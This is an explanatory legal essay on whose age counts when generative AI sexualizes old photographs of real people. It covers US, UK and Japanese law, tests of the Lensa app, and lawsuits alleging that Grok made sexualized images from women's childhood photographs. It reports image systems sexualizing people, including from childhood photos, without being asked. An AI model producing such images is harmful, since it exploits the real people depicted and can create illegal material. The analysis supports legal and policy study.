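# Whose age counts when editing old photographs of real people

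## Which three ages can an edit bring into conflict?

When someone uses generative AI to edit an old photograph of a real person, three ages can differ: the person's age when the photograph was taken, their age on the day of the edit, and the age they appear to be in the result. These differences usually don't matter, since a sharper or more colourful family portrait is harmless at any age, but they do matter when the result is sexual. Many legal systems have separate rules for sexual images of children and of adults, and a sexualized childhood photograph of someone who is now an adult does not clearly fall under either set.

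The source photograph is the picture given to the system, and the output is the picture it returns. *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey of the field by Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), similarly defines the task as taking a source image and a written instruction and producing an edited image.

Suppose a person born in March 1990 sat for a photograph in June 2004, so the age at capture is 14. In June 2026, someone gives that photograph to an editing system, so the age at edit is 36. The face in the output looks about 25, which is the depicted age.

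Age at capture and age at edit are calculated by subtracting the person's date of birth from the date the photograph was taken or edited, respectively. Age at capture is fixed, but age at edit depends on when someone makes the edit. With the same source photograph, it would have been 17 in June 2007 and 19 in June 2009, even if the two outputs had been identical. Depicted age is a judgement about how old the person in the output looks, and two viewers may judge differently. The broader term "apparent age" covers such judgements about any picture, including the source photograph. A 14-year-old may look 17 in a snapshot, but that changes neither of the calculated ages.

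### How one date becomes two

A camera records the person and makes the picture at the same moment, so "age when the image was made" has only one meaning for an unedited photograph. The 2004 photograph still shows a 14-year-old if somebody finds it in a drawer in 2026. But if somebody edits it in June 2026, the phrase could mean 14, the person's age when the photograph was taken in June 2004, or 36, their age when the edited file was made.

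The earlier wording of Texas's offence of possessing sexual material of children covered a child under 18 "at the time the image of the child was made". The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1621* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, keeps that test and adds another for a recognisable real person "whose image as a child younger than 18 years of age was used" to create, adapt or modify the material. The new definition expressly includes material made with AI software. For the person in the example, the age that counts under the new test is their age in the 2004 photograph, whatever the date on the edited file.

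The prosecution must also show that the accused knew, or should have known, that the child was under 18 when "the image of the child" was made. This requirement applies to edited material too, but the act does not specify whether the phrase then refers to the source photograph or the edited version. It presumably means the source photograph, because otherwise the new test would fail for anyone who had grown up by the time of the edit.

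### How systems use source photographs

Many edits alter a single picture. In a diffusion model, one of the designs that Zang and colleagues review, the software compresses the photograph into a code, adds random noise to it and then removes noise step by step, guided by the written instruction. Autoregressive models instead build the picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. Whichever design is used, the edit starts from one photograph, so there is only one age at capture.

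Other systems learn a subject's likeness from several photographs and then generate new pictures of it. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) did this by fine-tuning an existing image model, which means training it a little further on new material. They typically used three to five pictures of one subject and tied the subject to its own label. After about five minutes of training, the model could place the subject in scenes, poses and lighting that none of the pictures contained. The 30 test subjects were objects and animals, including backpacks, stuffed toys, dogs and cats.

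Consumer apps soon applied personalized training to faces. In *I Uploaded Photos of Myself to the New Lensa A.I. Portrait Generator*, Cascone described the portraits that the Lensa app made from 20 pictures of her face, which her husband had supplied without consulting her. The app trained a new model on those pictures alone and took 20 minutes to produce 100 portraits.

Some newer methods skip the separate training run. *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* (2025) reports that fine-tuning often takes three to five minutes per subject on high-end graphics processors, which is too slow for real-time use or for large numbers of people. *AgeBooth* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) needs only one reference picture of a person to generate portraits of them at a range of ages.

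A collection of photographs can have as many ages at capture as it has pictures. If someone trained a model on photographs of the person in the example taken in June 2000, June 2004 and June 2015, the ages at capture would be 10, 14 and 25, and the output would have no single age at capture.

This is an ordinary situation for software that makes faces older or younger. *MyTimeMachine* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains on 10 to 50 photographs of one person, spread over 20 to 40 years and each labelled with the person's true age. A general model of how an average face ages produces a first version at the requested age, and a small added network adjusts it to look more like the individual. During training, the software picks a target age, compares the generated face with real photographs taken within three years of that age, and scores it by the closest match. For a target of 30, it uses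 photographs from ages 27 to 33. But the same added network is used for every target age, and every training photograph helps to shape it, so a childhood picture in the collection would probably have some influence on a portrait at 25.

Unlike an ordinary editor, *MyTimeMachine* requires the ages at capture. *SelfAge* (Ito, Endo and Kanamori, 2025) also uses about three to five photographs of one person at different ages, but the ages printed on its example pictures come from an age estimator. These are apparent ages, which may differ from the person's real age at capture.

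### What different edits do to the depicted age

Restoration repairs faults such as blur and noise. Colourisation adds colour to a black-and-white photograph. Animation turns a still photograph into a short moving sequence. De-ageing makes the person look younger than in the source photograph, as when a film needs an actor of 60 to look 30. Age progression makes the person look older, for instance to suggest how a relative photographed at 40 might look at 60. Sexualisation makes a non-sexual picture sexual.

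*Face Time Traveller* (2026) treats de-ageing and age progression as one task, face ageing, with uses in film, games, medical analysis and forensic investigation, and in archives that want to show historical figures at several stages of life. The purpose of these edits is to change the depicted age, whereas restoration, colourisation and animation are meant to preserve it. A restored copy of the 2004 photograph should therefore still show someone who looks about 14.

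An edit can also change the depicted age without anyone asking for it. The survey by Zang and colleagues includes portrait enhancement as a category, which covers refining skin and adjusting make-up. Make-up can make a teenager look years older, while the age at capture and the age at edit stay the same.

A face edited to look 25 does not show how the person looked at 25. Qi and colleagues gave general-purpose ageing systems a picture of the actor Al Pacino at 68 and asked them to show him at 30. The results were realistic but did not match how he had looked at that age.

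### Whether the picture is sexual is a separate question

A colourised school portrait from 2004 shows a minor, a person under 18, but has no sexual content. A reporter for MIT Technology Review was an adult when she tried the avatar app Lensa, hoping for flattering portraits like those her colleagues had received. Of her 100 avatars, 16 were topless and another 14 put her in very skimpy clothes and overtly sexualized poses. Her case raised a question about sexual content but not about age. Both questions arise when a system sexualizes a childhood photograph, as avatar apps and chatbots have done with pictures of people who had since grown up.

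The legal line between sexual and non-sexual pictures varies by country. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Child Pornography* explains that a picture need not show sexual activity to be illegal, since a picture of a naked child may qualify if it is sufficiently suggestive. International treaties are narrower, according to the *Terminology Guidelines* (2025) from ECPAT, a network of organisations that campaign against the sexual exploitation of children. They do not cover pictures that sexualize a child through partial nudity or erotic posing without explicit sexual activity, and such pictures remain legal in many countries. Some national laws go further than the treaties. Australia's criminal code refers to a "sexual pose", and Norway's penal code covers depictions that sexualize children. The same edited picture may therefore be a crime in one country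 and lawful in another, even if both would treat the person as a minor.

### What consent does for minors and for adults

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors. Many statutes still call it child pornography. ECPAT advises against the older term outside legal contexts, partly because it may suggest that the child consented. The December 2024 UN Convention against Cybercrime does not use the term and applies to material that depicts, describes or represents anyone under 18.

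Consent is generally no defence here. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, the section of federal criminal law that defines child pornography, sets the limit at 18 and does not mention consent. The U.S. Department of Justice points out that a state's age of consent is also irrelevant. Where that age is 16, a 17-year-old may lawfully have sex, but a sexually explicit picture of that 17-year-old is illegal.

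In England and Wales, the *Protection of Children Act 1978* contains an exception to the general rule. Consent can matter if the child was 16 or over and the defendant proves that the two were married, in a civil partnership or living together in an enduring relationship at the time of the offence. The exception does not protect someone who shows the picture to other people.

For intimate images (nude or sexual pictures) of adults, the case usually depends on consent. An adult may agree to such an image being made and published, and the offence is to go ahead without that agreement. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, describes offences of sharing an intimate photograph or film without consent, and its guidance also covers manipulated and computer-made images.

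The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) contains both approaches. It makes it a crime to publish certain "digital forgeries" online. These are intimate pictures of an identifiable person, including altered photographs, that are made with software and that a reasonable viewer could not tell from authentic ones. If the person is an adult, the prosecution must show that the publisher had no consent and intended or caused harm, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the matter is not of public concern. The maximum prison sentence is two years.

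If the person is a minor, the act has no consent requirement, but the prosecution must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum prison sentence rises to three years. These offences do not cover pictures that meet the federal definition of child pornography, which other statutes punish with far longer sentences. A first conviction for producing such material carries 15 to 30 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

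The choice between the adult offence and the offence involving minors depends on whether the person in the picture "is a minor", but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not say when to measure the person's age. The omission hardly matters for a photograph published soon after it is taken. It does matter if the person in the example, aged 36, agrees to a sexualized edit of the 2004 photograph and to its publication. If age at edit governs, the output is an intimate image of a consenting adult, and there is usually no offence. If age at capture governs, it is a sexual image of a minor, and the 36-year-old's agreement generally makes no difference. If depicted age governs, the outcome depends on whether the person looks 25 or 17 to viewers.

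## What happened when adults' childhood photographs went through image generators?

Olivia Snow, an adult, reported that in December 2022 she tested the avatar app Lensa with portraits of her own face as a child, and it returned sexualized pictures. In January 2026, Ashley St. Clair, then 27, alleged in a lawsuit that strangers had used the chatbot Grok to alter a clothed photograph of her at 14. Six months later, a woman in her 20s joined a class action, alleging that her stepfather had used Grok to make pictures from a photograph of her at about 11.

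### Olivia Snow's test of Lensa

Prisma Labs launched Lensa in 2018 as a photo editor. The app went viral in late 2022 because of a feature called Magic Avatars, according to Miltner's (2024) study of the English-language press coverage, *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society*. Magic Avatars used Stable Diffusion, an image model released that August. After paying about $36 for an annual subscription, users bought portraits in batches of 50 for $3.99 or 200 for $7.99.

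Snow described her results in WIRED. *Avatars Gone Wild*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI about the Lensa tests, summarises two of her uploads. The app produced nude images when she uploaded pictures of herself at academic conferences, and pictures of her younger self in sexualized poses when she uploaded childhood portraits of her face.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a user who uploaded a mix of childhood photographs and selfies and got nude pictures with an adolescent or childlike face and an adult body. The user may well have been Snow again, so the firm's account is not independent confirmation of hers. The depicted age in such pictures can be unclear, because a viewer who looked mainly at the face would judge the person much younger than one who looked mainly at the body.

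Lensa's terms of service prohibited nudes and photos of minors, and the app asked users to confirm that they were adults. Gabb, a company that sells phones for children, reports that the app's advice on getting avatars users would like listed "Kids" and "Nudes" under "Bad photo examples", alongside group shots, animals and covered faces. A user could easily take this to mean that photos of children would produce poor avatars, and miss that the terms banned them.

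Snow could truthfully confirm that she was an adult. The confirmation concerned the user's age at the time of the edit, which was also the subject's age then because the photographs were of Snow herself. An adult uploading pictures of somebody else's child could have truthfully given the same confirmation.

Whether Snow broke the rule against photos of minors depends on whether the rule refers to a person's age when the photo was taken or when it was edited. The first reading is more natural, because a portrait of Snow at 10, for example, shows a child. On that reading, her upload broke the terms, and the app processed it anyway.

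Prisma Labs' general answer to complaints about Magic Avatars was that all genders faced "sporadic sexualization", MIT Technology Review reported. That answer does not address childhood photographs. It also did not satisfy the magazine's reporter, because somebody at the company had chosen the app's settings. When she told the app that she was male, it showed her clothed and looking assertive, and she could recognise herself in the pictures. She thought the male option probably applied different written instructions. If so, the company chose the instructions, and a user who uploaded a portrait had little control over whether the result would be sexual.

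### What two informal tests can show

In the reporter's test, 30 of the 100 avatars made from her adult photographs were sexualized. *Avatars Gone Wild* reports that the app produced fewer such pictures of white women, and fewer still with the male setting. Other users got similar results from pictures with no sexual content. Brandee Barker, whom Mishcon de Reya describes as a tech expert and advocate, uploaded only headshots, and several of her avatars were half-clothed. Pictures of the aviator Amelia Earhart produced a nude image.

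In Barker's case the app had to invent the body and clothing, because her headshots showed neither. MIT Technology Review traced the app's tendency to sexualize women partly to Stable Diffusion's training data, a vast set of internet pictures in which naked and barely dressed women are common. This suggests that the app sexualized Snow's face as a girl in the same way it sexualized women's faces, because no safeguard treated her childhood portraits differently. Her two uploads fit that explanation, since the conference photographs and the childhood portraits both led to sexualized pictures.

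The tests cannot show how often this happened. All 100 of the reporter's avatars came from one woman's photographs. Even if each avatar were an independent draw, chance alone would leave her share of sexualized pictures uncertain, between 22% and 40%, and that range would apply only to her. *Avatars Gone Wild* gives no count for Snow, so it can't be used to compare how often childhood and adult portraits came back sexualized. The journalists also ran their tests because users had complained, and people who received ordinary avatars had less reason to write about them.

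For a better comparison, researchers would recruit many adults and run the same number of childhood and adult photographs of each person through the generators. Other people would then judge the outputs without knowing which photographs they came from. But the researchers would risk producing illegal images of children, which may be one reason the evidence consists of anecdotes.

Snow's single case, if reported accurately, is enough to show that a ban in the terms of service and a question about the user's age did not keep childhood photographs out of Lensa, and that the app could sexualize them without any request for sexual content. Within days, the reporter tested the same app and also got nudity without requesting it, which makes Snow's report more credible.

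### Ashley St. Clair's allegations against xAI

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is built into his social media platform X. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it more than once, so some court papers and news reports use other names for the company.

St. Clair is a writer and political strategist who has a child with Musk. Her law firm, C.A. Goldberg, filed her suit against xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, she alleges that Grok altered a photograph of her at 14, fully dressed, so that she appeared in a bikini. St. Clair, who is Jewish, also alleges that it produced pictures of her as an adult in sexualized positions and in a bikini with swastikas on it.

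In Snow's test, the subject uploaded the photographs, whereas St. Clair says strangers uploaded hers. According to her complaint, quoted in The Independent, X users "dug up photos of St. Clair fully clothed at 14 years old" and asked Grok to undress her. She also told Fortune (2026) that users were using pictures from her X profile. Posting a photograph of oneself lets other people see it, but does not imply consent to a sexualized version.

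St. Clair says she reported the pictures after they began to appear in 2025. By her account, X first replied that they did not violate its policies, and later promised not to allow the use or alteration of images of her without her consent. In the complaint, she calls that promise a lie. She also alleges that X retaliated by removing her premium subscription and verification mark and stopping her from earning money through an account with a million followers.

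When the Associated Press asked xAI about the suit, the company replied only "Legacy Media Lies". It did not identify any allegation as false or mention the photograph taken at age 14, so the reply is at most a general denial. The day before the suit, X had announced that Grok would stop editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing in places where that is illegal.

The company has given a fuller answer in a British case, in which Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, is suing over sexualized pictures of her that Grok users generated. The company argues that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok AI's creation of child sexual*. This defence depends on what viewers believe about the output, not on the subject's age in the source photograph.

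### Where the St. Clair proceedings stand

So far St. Clair and xAI have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. On the day she sued, xAI moved her case to the federal court in Manhattan. It also sued her in a federal court in Texas, alleging that she had agreed to terms requiring lawsuits against the company to be filed there. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, called the countersuit "jolting" and said she had never seen a defendant do this.

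The New York judge was Andrew L. Carter Jr., according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026). St. Clair asked for immediate court orders to stop further deepfakes. Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026) reports that the judge denied the request in January but told the company to explain why he should not grant such an order. He also asked why the case should not go to Texas.

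By July the case was being transferred there. St. Clair had petitioned a federal appeals court to intervene and wanted the transfer delayed until it ruled. The judge refused because St. Clair had not shown that her petition was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

Meanwhile, St. Clair tried to get xAI's Texas suit against her dismissed. In April she called the suit, which is before Judge Reed O'Connor, "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360, *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair*). The company replied in August that she had broken its terms by suing in New York (Brewer 2026, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). St. Clair answered that its New York legal fees could not support a claim against her (Brewer 2026, *Mother Of Musk's Child Calls XAI Contract Breach Claim Faulty*). On 20 October the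 judge refused to dismiss the suit (Clough 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*).

Courts have disagreed about whether such terms bind users. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, by the law professor Goldman (2026), discusses the Texas order and two other rulings from the same month. A New York court enforced X's terms and sent a user's lawsuit to Texas. A California court refused to hold a Grok subscriber to an arbitration clause because the notice about the terms was at the very bottom of the sign-up page, where he had no reason to look.

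None of these rulings in St. Clair's case decides whether Grok made the pictures she describes or whether making them was unlawful. The refusal of an immediate order in January did not mean the judge thought her allegations were false, and the October ruling did not establish that she had broken a contract.

Even a final judgment might not settle whose age counts. St. Clair is suing for infliction of emotional distress, among other claims, and her lawyer describes the core of the case as nonconsensual images of "girls and women" from an unsafe product. A court could accept that argument for all the pictures, including those made from adult photographs, without deciding whether the altered photograph of her at 14 shows a minor or a woman of 27.

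### A family photograph of a girl of about 11

Three teenagers in Tennessee began a class action against xAI earlier in 2026. In July their lawyers added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. One of the new plaintiffs, Jane Doe 4, is a woman in her 20s in Wyoming. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that she alleges her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photograph of her at about age 11. He also allegedly traded them online.

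Her lawyers at Lieff Cabraser quote her description of the photograph, which showed her asleep on a couch in an oversized panda pyjama shirt. They describe the results as explicit deepfakes of her as a child. Police charged the stepfather with child exploitation offences after searching his devices, and he died by suicide two days after the search. No court will try those charges, but the civil case may still test the claims about xAI.

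Jane Doe 4 was an adult when at least some of the edits took place. According to the complaint, xAI sent only one report about her case, in February 2026, after the stepfather had asked for a picture of a violent sexual assault. It sent the report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports from internet companies in the United States. Jane Doe 4 was in her 20s in July, so she would have been at least 19 in February.

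Her lawyers say that the report contained only the original, non-sexual photograph and none of the generated pictures. If so, anyone who opened it would have seen an ordinary picture of a sleeping child, with no sign of what Grok had made from it or that the child had since grown up. The complaint also accuses the company of withholding, despite repeated requests, the stepfather's IP address, which could have helped investigators locate him. The company did not respond to a request for comment from NPR, the broadcaster that produced the story.

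The other new plaintiff, Jane Doe 5, was 14 in a photograph from her eighth-grade graduation. An adult relative of a classmate allegedly used Grok to sexualize it. Her mother speaks for her in the lawyers' announcement, and Jane Doe 5 may still be a minor, so this may not be a case of an adult's childhood photograph.

The lawyers want to represent everyone in the United States whose "real images as minors" somebody used to produce sexually explicit content, through Grok or through apps built on Stability AI's models. That definition depends on how old the person was when the photograph was taken, so it includes both Jane Doe 4 and the Tennessee teenagers, whatever their ages now. A picture edited to make the person look 25 would also qualify if the source photograph showed her at 15. This is only the plaintiffs' proposal, and a court must approve a class before the case can proceed on its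 behalf.

Nobody seems to know how many other adults are in a similar position. By late November 2026, individuals had filed more than a dozen lawsuits alleging that Grok generated sexual images of them as minors or adults, according to The Straits Times. Virginia and Oregon had also sued. Virginia's complaint cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok posted more than 20,000 sexualized images depicting children on X between December 2025 and January 2026. The estimate presumably depends on how old the people in the images look. If so, it would count images of today's children together with images made from adults' childhood photographs.

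### How the three cases compare

| | Olivia Snow | Ashley St. Clair | Jane Doe 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at capture | Childhood | 14 | About 11 |
| Age at edit | Adult | 26 or 27 | At least 19 in February 2026 |
| Depicted age | Her younger self | Probably about 14 | A child, according to her lawyers |
| Who supplied the photograph | Snow | Users of X | Her stepfather |
| Did she agree? | To portraits, but she did not ask for sexual ones | No | No |
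| Basis | Her own report | Allegation | Allegation |

St. Clair's depicted age is inferred from her complaint, which describes a change of clothing. An edit like that would not normally change how old her face looks.

A rule based on age at the time of editing would treat all three women as adults, so the outcome would depend on consent. St. Clair and Jane Doe 4 would still have a strong complaint because, by their accounts, other people made the pictures without asking them. Snow's position would be less clear. She chose the photographs, paid for the portraits and agreed to let the app make them, but she did not ask for sexualized pictures, so her case would depend on what exactly she had agreed to.

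If age when the photograph was taken is what counts, all three count as minors, and Snow's agreement generally no longer matters. Going by the age shown in the image gives the same result for the outputs in the table, but it is harder to apply to the mixed upload, where the face looked young and the body did not.

The user's age is a poor substitute for any of these. Lensa's question was about the right person only because Snow was both the user and the subject. If Grok had asked the stepfather whether he was an adult, he could have answered truthfully, but his answer would have provided no information about the girl on the couch.

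None of the three women wanted a sexual picture of herself as a child, so their cases do not distinguish the harm of sexualizing a childhood photograph from the harm of doing so without agreement. Jane Doe 4 says that her stepfather used Grok "to steal my childhood", which suggests that the childhood element matters in itself. But if the 36-year-old in the earlier example freely asked for the edit, she would have no such complaint, and any reason to refuse her would have to be something other than a violation of her wishes.

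## Does protection end when the child in the photograph grows up?

In Japan, protection does not end when a photographed child turns eighteen. In January 2020, five judges of the Supreme Court of Japan unanimously upheld a designer's conviction for producing child pornography (*2017 (A) 242*). He had made the images in 2009 from photographs in books first published between 1982 and 1984. By then, the girls in the photographs had long been adults. The judges did not have to decide whether an adult can consent to such an image, and Japanese scholars disagree about that.

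### How 34 charged images became three

The designer, who lived in Gifu, traced photographs of naked girls with image-editing software and added colour and shading. Sherman reports in *Japan's 1st CG Child 'Pornography' Defendant Sentenced to 300,000-Yen Fine After Appeal* that books of such photographs circulated widely in Japan before the child pornography law of 1999. According to The Japan Times, the designer sold his images online to three people for a total of ¥4,410 and told reporters that they were art.

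Prosecutors charged the defendant over 34 images. For each one, they had to prove that the girl in the source photograph was real, that she was under 18 when it was taken, and that the new image depicted her. The Tokyo High Court's appeal judgment, *児童買春，児童ポルノに係る行為等の処罰及び児童の保護等に関する法律違反被告事件* (2017), describes how the trial court applied these requirements.

Seven images failed because the doctor had judged the girl's age from a different photograph than the one the designer had used. Six more failed because the police had only data files and could not find the published book, so someone might already have altered the pictures. The doctor had estimated ages from physical development, a method the trial court trusted only in the clearest cases, so it accepted just four of the remaining 21 as pictures of someone under 18. One of those four did not match its source closely enough, and the designer's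 conviction rested on the other three.

All this evidence concerned the girls' age when they were photographed. There was no doubt that they were adults by 2009, so the prosecution would have failed on all 34 images if the law had required them to be under 18 that year.

The trial court gave the designer a suspended one-year prison sentence and a fine of ¥300,000. The High Court kept the fine, dropped the prison sentence and acquitted him of distributing an earlier collection, because none of its 18 images qualified as child pornography.

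### What the Supreme Court decided

The Japanese act defines a child as a person under 18, and child pornography as a photograph, electronic record or other object that depicts certain sexual or naked images of a child. It does not specify when the person must be under 18, and both sides based their arguments on that omission.

*ＣＧ描画画像の「児童ポルノ」該当性* (Maeda 前田, 2020), a law professor's comment on the decision, summarises the defence's case. The designer's lawyers argued that "the image of a child" cannot include the image of an adult as she looked in childhood, and that courts may not stretch a criminal statute so far. They also pointed to a separate production offence in the same act, which applies when an offender makes a child pose. Only someone who is still a child can be made to pose as one, so they concluded that "production" always requires a person who is a child at the time. In the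 Supreme Court, they added that the opposite reading would turn people who died long ago into "children", according to *性的姿態の描写についての児童ポルノ提供目的製造罪の成立と描写されている人物がその製造時点において18歳未満であることの要否* (Ueda 上田).

The trial court reasoned that if the person had to be under 18 at the time of production, anyone could freely copy and pass on a sexual photograph of a child from the day that child turned 18. The High Court agreed that such a photograph remains a record of a violation of the child's rights. That reasoning applies better to copies of an existing picture than to new ones, so the High Court added that making a new picture of someone who has grown up also encourages people to see children as sexual objects. It also noted that the designer's offence, production for distribution, does not require making a child pose, which is a separate offence.

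The Supreme Court of Japan agreed with the result, holding that anyone who produces, for distribution, an object that depicts a sexual image of a real child commits the offence, even if that person has turned 18 by the time the object is produced.

The court also held that the child must be real, so a picture of an imaginary child is not child pornography under the Japanese act, however young the figure looks. The source photograph is therefore essential, because it links the new picture to an actual person and provides the evidence of her age.

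The decision interprets the act as it stood before a 2014 amendment, which narrowed the definition of naked images and made it a crime to possess child pornography for one's own sexual gratification. The amended act still defines a child as a person under 18 and refers to the image of a child, so the holding on age very probably applies to it too.

### Whose rights does a new image violate?

The Supreme Court gave no reasons for either holding, as Ueda points out. One of the five judges, Atsushi Yamaguchi, agreed with the decision and explained his own view in a concurring opinion.

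Yamaguchi regarded recording a real child's sexual image as sexual exploitation in itself. If other people then see the image, they may exploit the child further. The production offence therefore protects an interest in not becoming the target of such exploitation. In his view, that interest continues after the child turns 18 and deserves equal protection.

The Tokyo High Court had taken a different view when it sentenced the designer. Because the photographs were 25 to 27 years old when he used them, the judges thought his images had probably not infringed any child's rights in a concrete way. They regarded his conduct as unlawful only because it encouraged a climate in which people see children as sexual objects. Sherman accurately reported the remark about the photographs' age, but a reader might mistake it for a reason to acquit. The court convicted him and used the remark only to explain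 why a fine was enough.

The remark may also depend on something peculiar to the case. Earlier in the judgment, the High Court observed that when a photograph predates the 1999 act, nobody has violated the child's rights through child pornography as the act defines it. If that was part of the reason for the lenient sentence, the remark is a poor guide to cases involving photographs from 2004 or 2015.

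As a general objection to lasting protection, the High Court's remark assumes that only someone who is still a child can lose anything. Jane Doe 4's allegations show why that is doubtful. She was an adult when her stepfather allegedly had Grok make at least some of the pictures, and she is the person viewers see in them. If he did, he wronged a real, identifiable person, and her being an adult does not make the pictures less exploitative. Yamaguchi's view explains this better than the High Court's remark.

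The designer's lawyers argued that if the law covers a woman who has grown up, it protects an adult's honour and privacy, which was not its purpose. There is some truth in this, because the person embarrassed is an adult. But others have sexualized her childhood, and a law against the sexual exploitation of children can sensibly cover that for as long as she lives.

Yamaguchi's reasoning applies less clearly to a sexualized edit of an ordinary photograph. He was discussing pictures in which a camera had recorded a naked child, so the exploitation began in childhood and continued later. When someone sexualizes a 36-year-old woman's school portrait from when she was 14, the exploitation begins with the edit. His statement that the interest continues after 18 is broad enough to include her, but the case did not require him to consider such an edit.

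His view also has difficulty with pictures of people who have died. If the interest belongs to a living adult, it may end when she dies, but the Supreme Court did not require the person in the picture to be alive. Ueda sees a possible conflict here and proposes instead that the law protects the sexual self-determination of the child as she was in the picture. On his account, nothing that happens later, including her turning eighteen or dying, changes what others do to that child when they spread the picture.

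The designer would be convicted under each of these accounts, which differ mainly in whom they count as the victim. Maeda is persuaded by the High Court's concern for children in general, and thinks it would be plainly unjust if punishment became impossible once the person turned 18. But he adds that how much time may pass should depend on the purpose of the law and on public attitudes, which would allow a time limit that the Supreme Court did not mention.

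### The Nagoya judgment on AI-generated images

On 4 June 2026, the Nagoya District Court sentenced a former primary school teacher to three and a half years in prison. Jiji Press' *Japan Court Recognizes AI-Created Naked Girl Images as Child Porn* describes the case as the first in Japan to apply the child pornography law to possession of AI-generated sexual deepfakes. The sentence also covered other acts, such as sharing secretly filmed videos of three girls changing their clothes.

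Jiji Press' fuller Japanese account, *AI生成画像も「児童ポルノ」と認定=画像共有の元教諭に実刑*, reports that the teacher sent photographs of two girls, taken during school activities, to another member of a teachers' chat group and had that member create naked versions on an AI image-editing website. The judge found that the faces and poses were the same as in the source photographs, and that the results were realistic enough for a viewer to believe the girls had been photographed naked.

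The designer had started from photographs of naked girls, but in the Nagoya case the software generated the nudity. Until then it was uncertain whether such a picture depicts the image of a real child. In the lecture slides *日本法の児童ポルノの児童性・実在性の立証*, defence lawyer Okumura (奥村, 2025) interpreted the 2020 decision as requiring that the pose and body, as well as the child, be real to some degree. He expected prosecutors to struggle to prove this for generative AI. He suggested defamation as an alternative, citing a 2021 Tokyo District Court conviction over faked pictures that implied a person had appeared in a pornographic video.

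Okumura quotes the explanation by the lawmakers behind the 1999 act that a composite picture may be child pornography if it shows most of a real child's body with parts of another person's body added. According to Maeda, the trial court in the designer's case considered a composite of one child's face and another child's naked body to be a picture of the second child, provided that she was real.

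An AI system can generate a body that belongs to nobody, so there may be no second child in the image. The Nagoya judge's emphasis on the face and pose offers one way to resolve this, because both came from the pupils' photographs. A portrait showing only a face, like those Snow uploaded to Lensa, contains much less of the child, so a court might decide differently about an image made from it.

Neither of Jiji's reports mentions a ruling on when to measure the girls' age, and the judge had little reason to make one. The offences took place between May 2023 and March 2025, and the girls attended primary school, so they would have been minors both when they were photographed and when the photographs were edited.

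To prosecute a sexualized edit of the 2004 photograph, a Japanese prosecutor would probably need both cases. The prosecutor would use the Supreme Court's decision to answer the argument that the person is now 36, and the Nagoya judgment to support the claim that an image with an invented naked body can still be an image of a real child. But the Nagoya judgment came from a district court and does not bind other courts.

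### Can the grown person give permission?

Suppose the 36-year-old wants the edit and agrees to its publication. The Tokyo High Court noted that a child's own agreement to a picture does not prevent the offence, but that principle concerns people still too young to decide. The Supreme Court did not rule on an adult's agreement.

Ueda argues that a woman's agreement as an adult would not excuse publishing a sexual picture of her as a child. He compares Japan's child pornography act with a separate law against publishing private sexual pictures, which covers people of any age. Under that law, a person who agrees when photographed that outsiders may see the picture cannot withdraw the agreement later. Someone who did not agree then can still agree at publication, in which case there is no offence. From the rule against withdrawal, Ueda infers that the decision about how widely to share a sexual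 picture belongs to the person as she was when photographed.

If that person was under 18, the law assumes that she could not make such a decision and treats her as having refused. Ueda considers this refusal permanent. The table shows how he thinks the two sets of rules apply to publication.

| | The picture shows an adult | The picture shows a child |
|---|---|---|
| The person agreed when photographed | No offence, even after a change of mind | Offence |
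| The person agrees at publication | No offence | Offence |
| The person died without ever agreeing | Offence, though some scholars disagree | Offence |

Ueda accepts that, on this view, a woman of 30 who publishes a sexual picture of herself as a child commits an offence, although she is the only person in it. He argues that a 17-year-old who does the same should not be punished, because the law considers her judgement immature. For this purpose he treats the child in the picture and the later adult as separate people, so the law protects the child even from the adult she becomes.

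Another scholar, Watanabe, doubts that an adult with full powers of judgement can have no say over such a picture. Ueda replies that adults don't have full control over their past pictures either, since someone who agreed to publication at 25 cannot undo that agreement at 35.

This reply does not fully answer Watanabe. The rule for adults prevents a later refusal but allows a later agreement, which is what the 36-year-old wants to give. Ueda needs another reason to deny her what he allows someone photographed as an adult. He gives one in a footnote, explaining that the child's presumed refusal still applies after she grows up because spreading such pictures encourages people to see children as sexual objects.

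Her power to waive the protection therefore depends on whom the law protects. If it protects only her, as Yamaguchi's opinion suggests, it is hard to see why she could not waive it as an adult, but if it also protects other children, she cannot waive it for them. The High Court took the wider view but offered no evidence that any particular picture changes how people see children. The argument for protecting other children is fairly strong when a picture is on a public website, where strangers see a sexualized child and know nothing of the adult's agreement, and much weaker when it never leaves her own computer.

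The age of the source photographs is another difficulty for Ueda. The designer's photographs came from books published before 1999, and no child pornography act then presumed that a child refused. He concedes that only concern for other children could justify applying the presumption to these photographs, and he criticises the Supreme Court for not addressing the point. The difficulty is smaller for a sexualized edit of a clothed photograph, even if the photograph is older than the act, because a child who agreed to a school portrait did not agree to a sexual picture.

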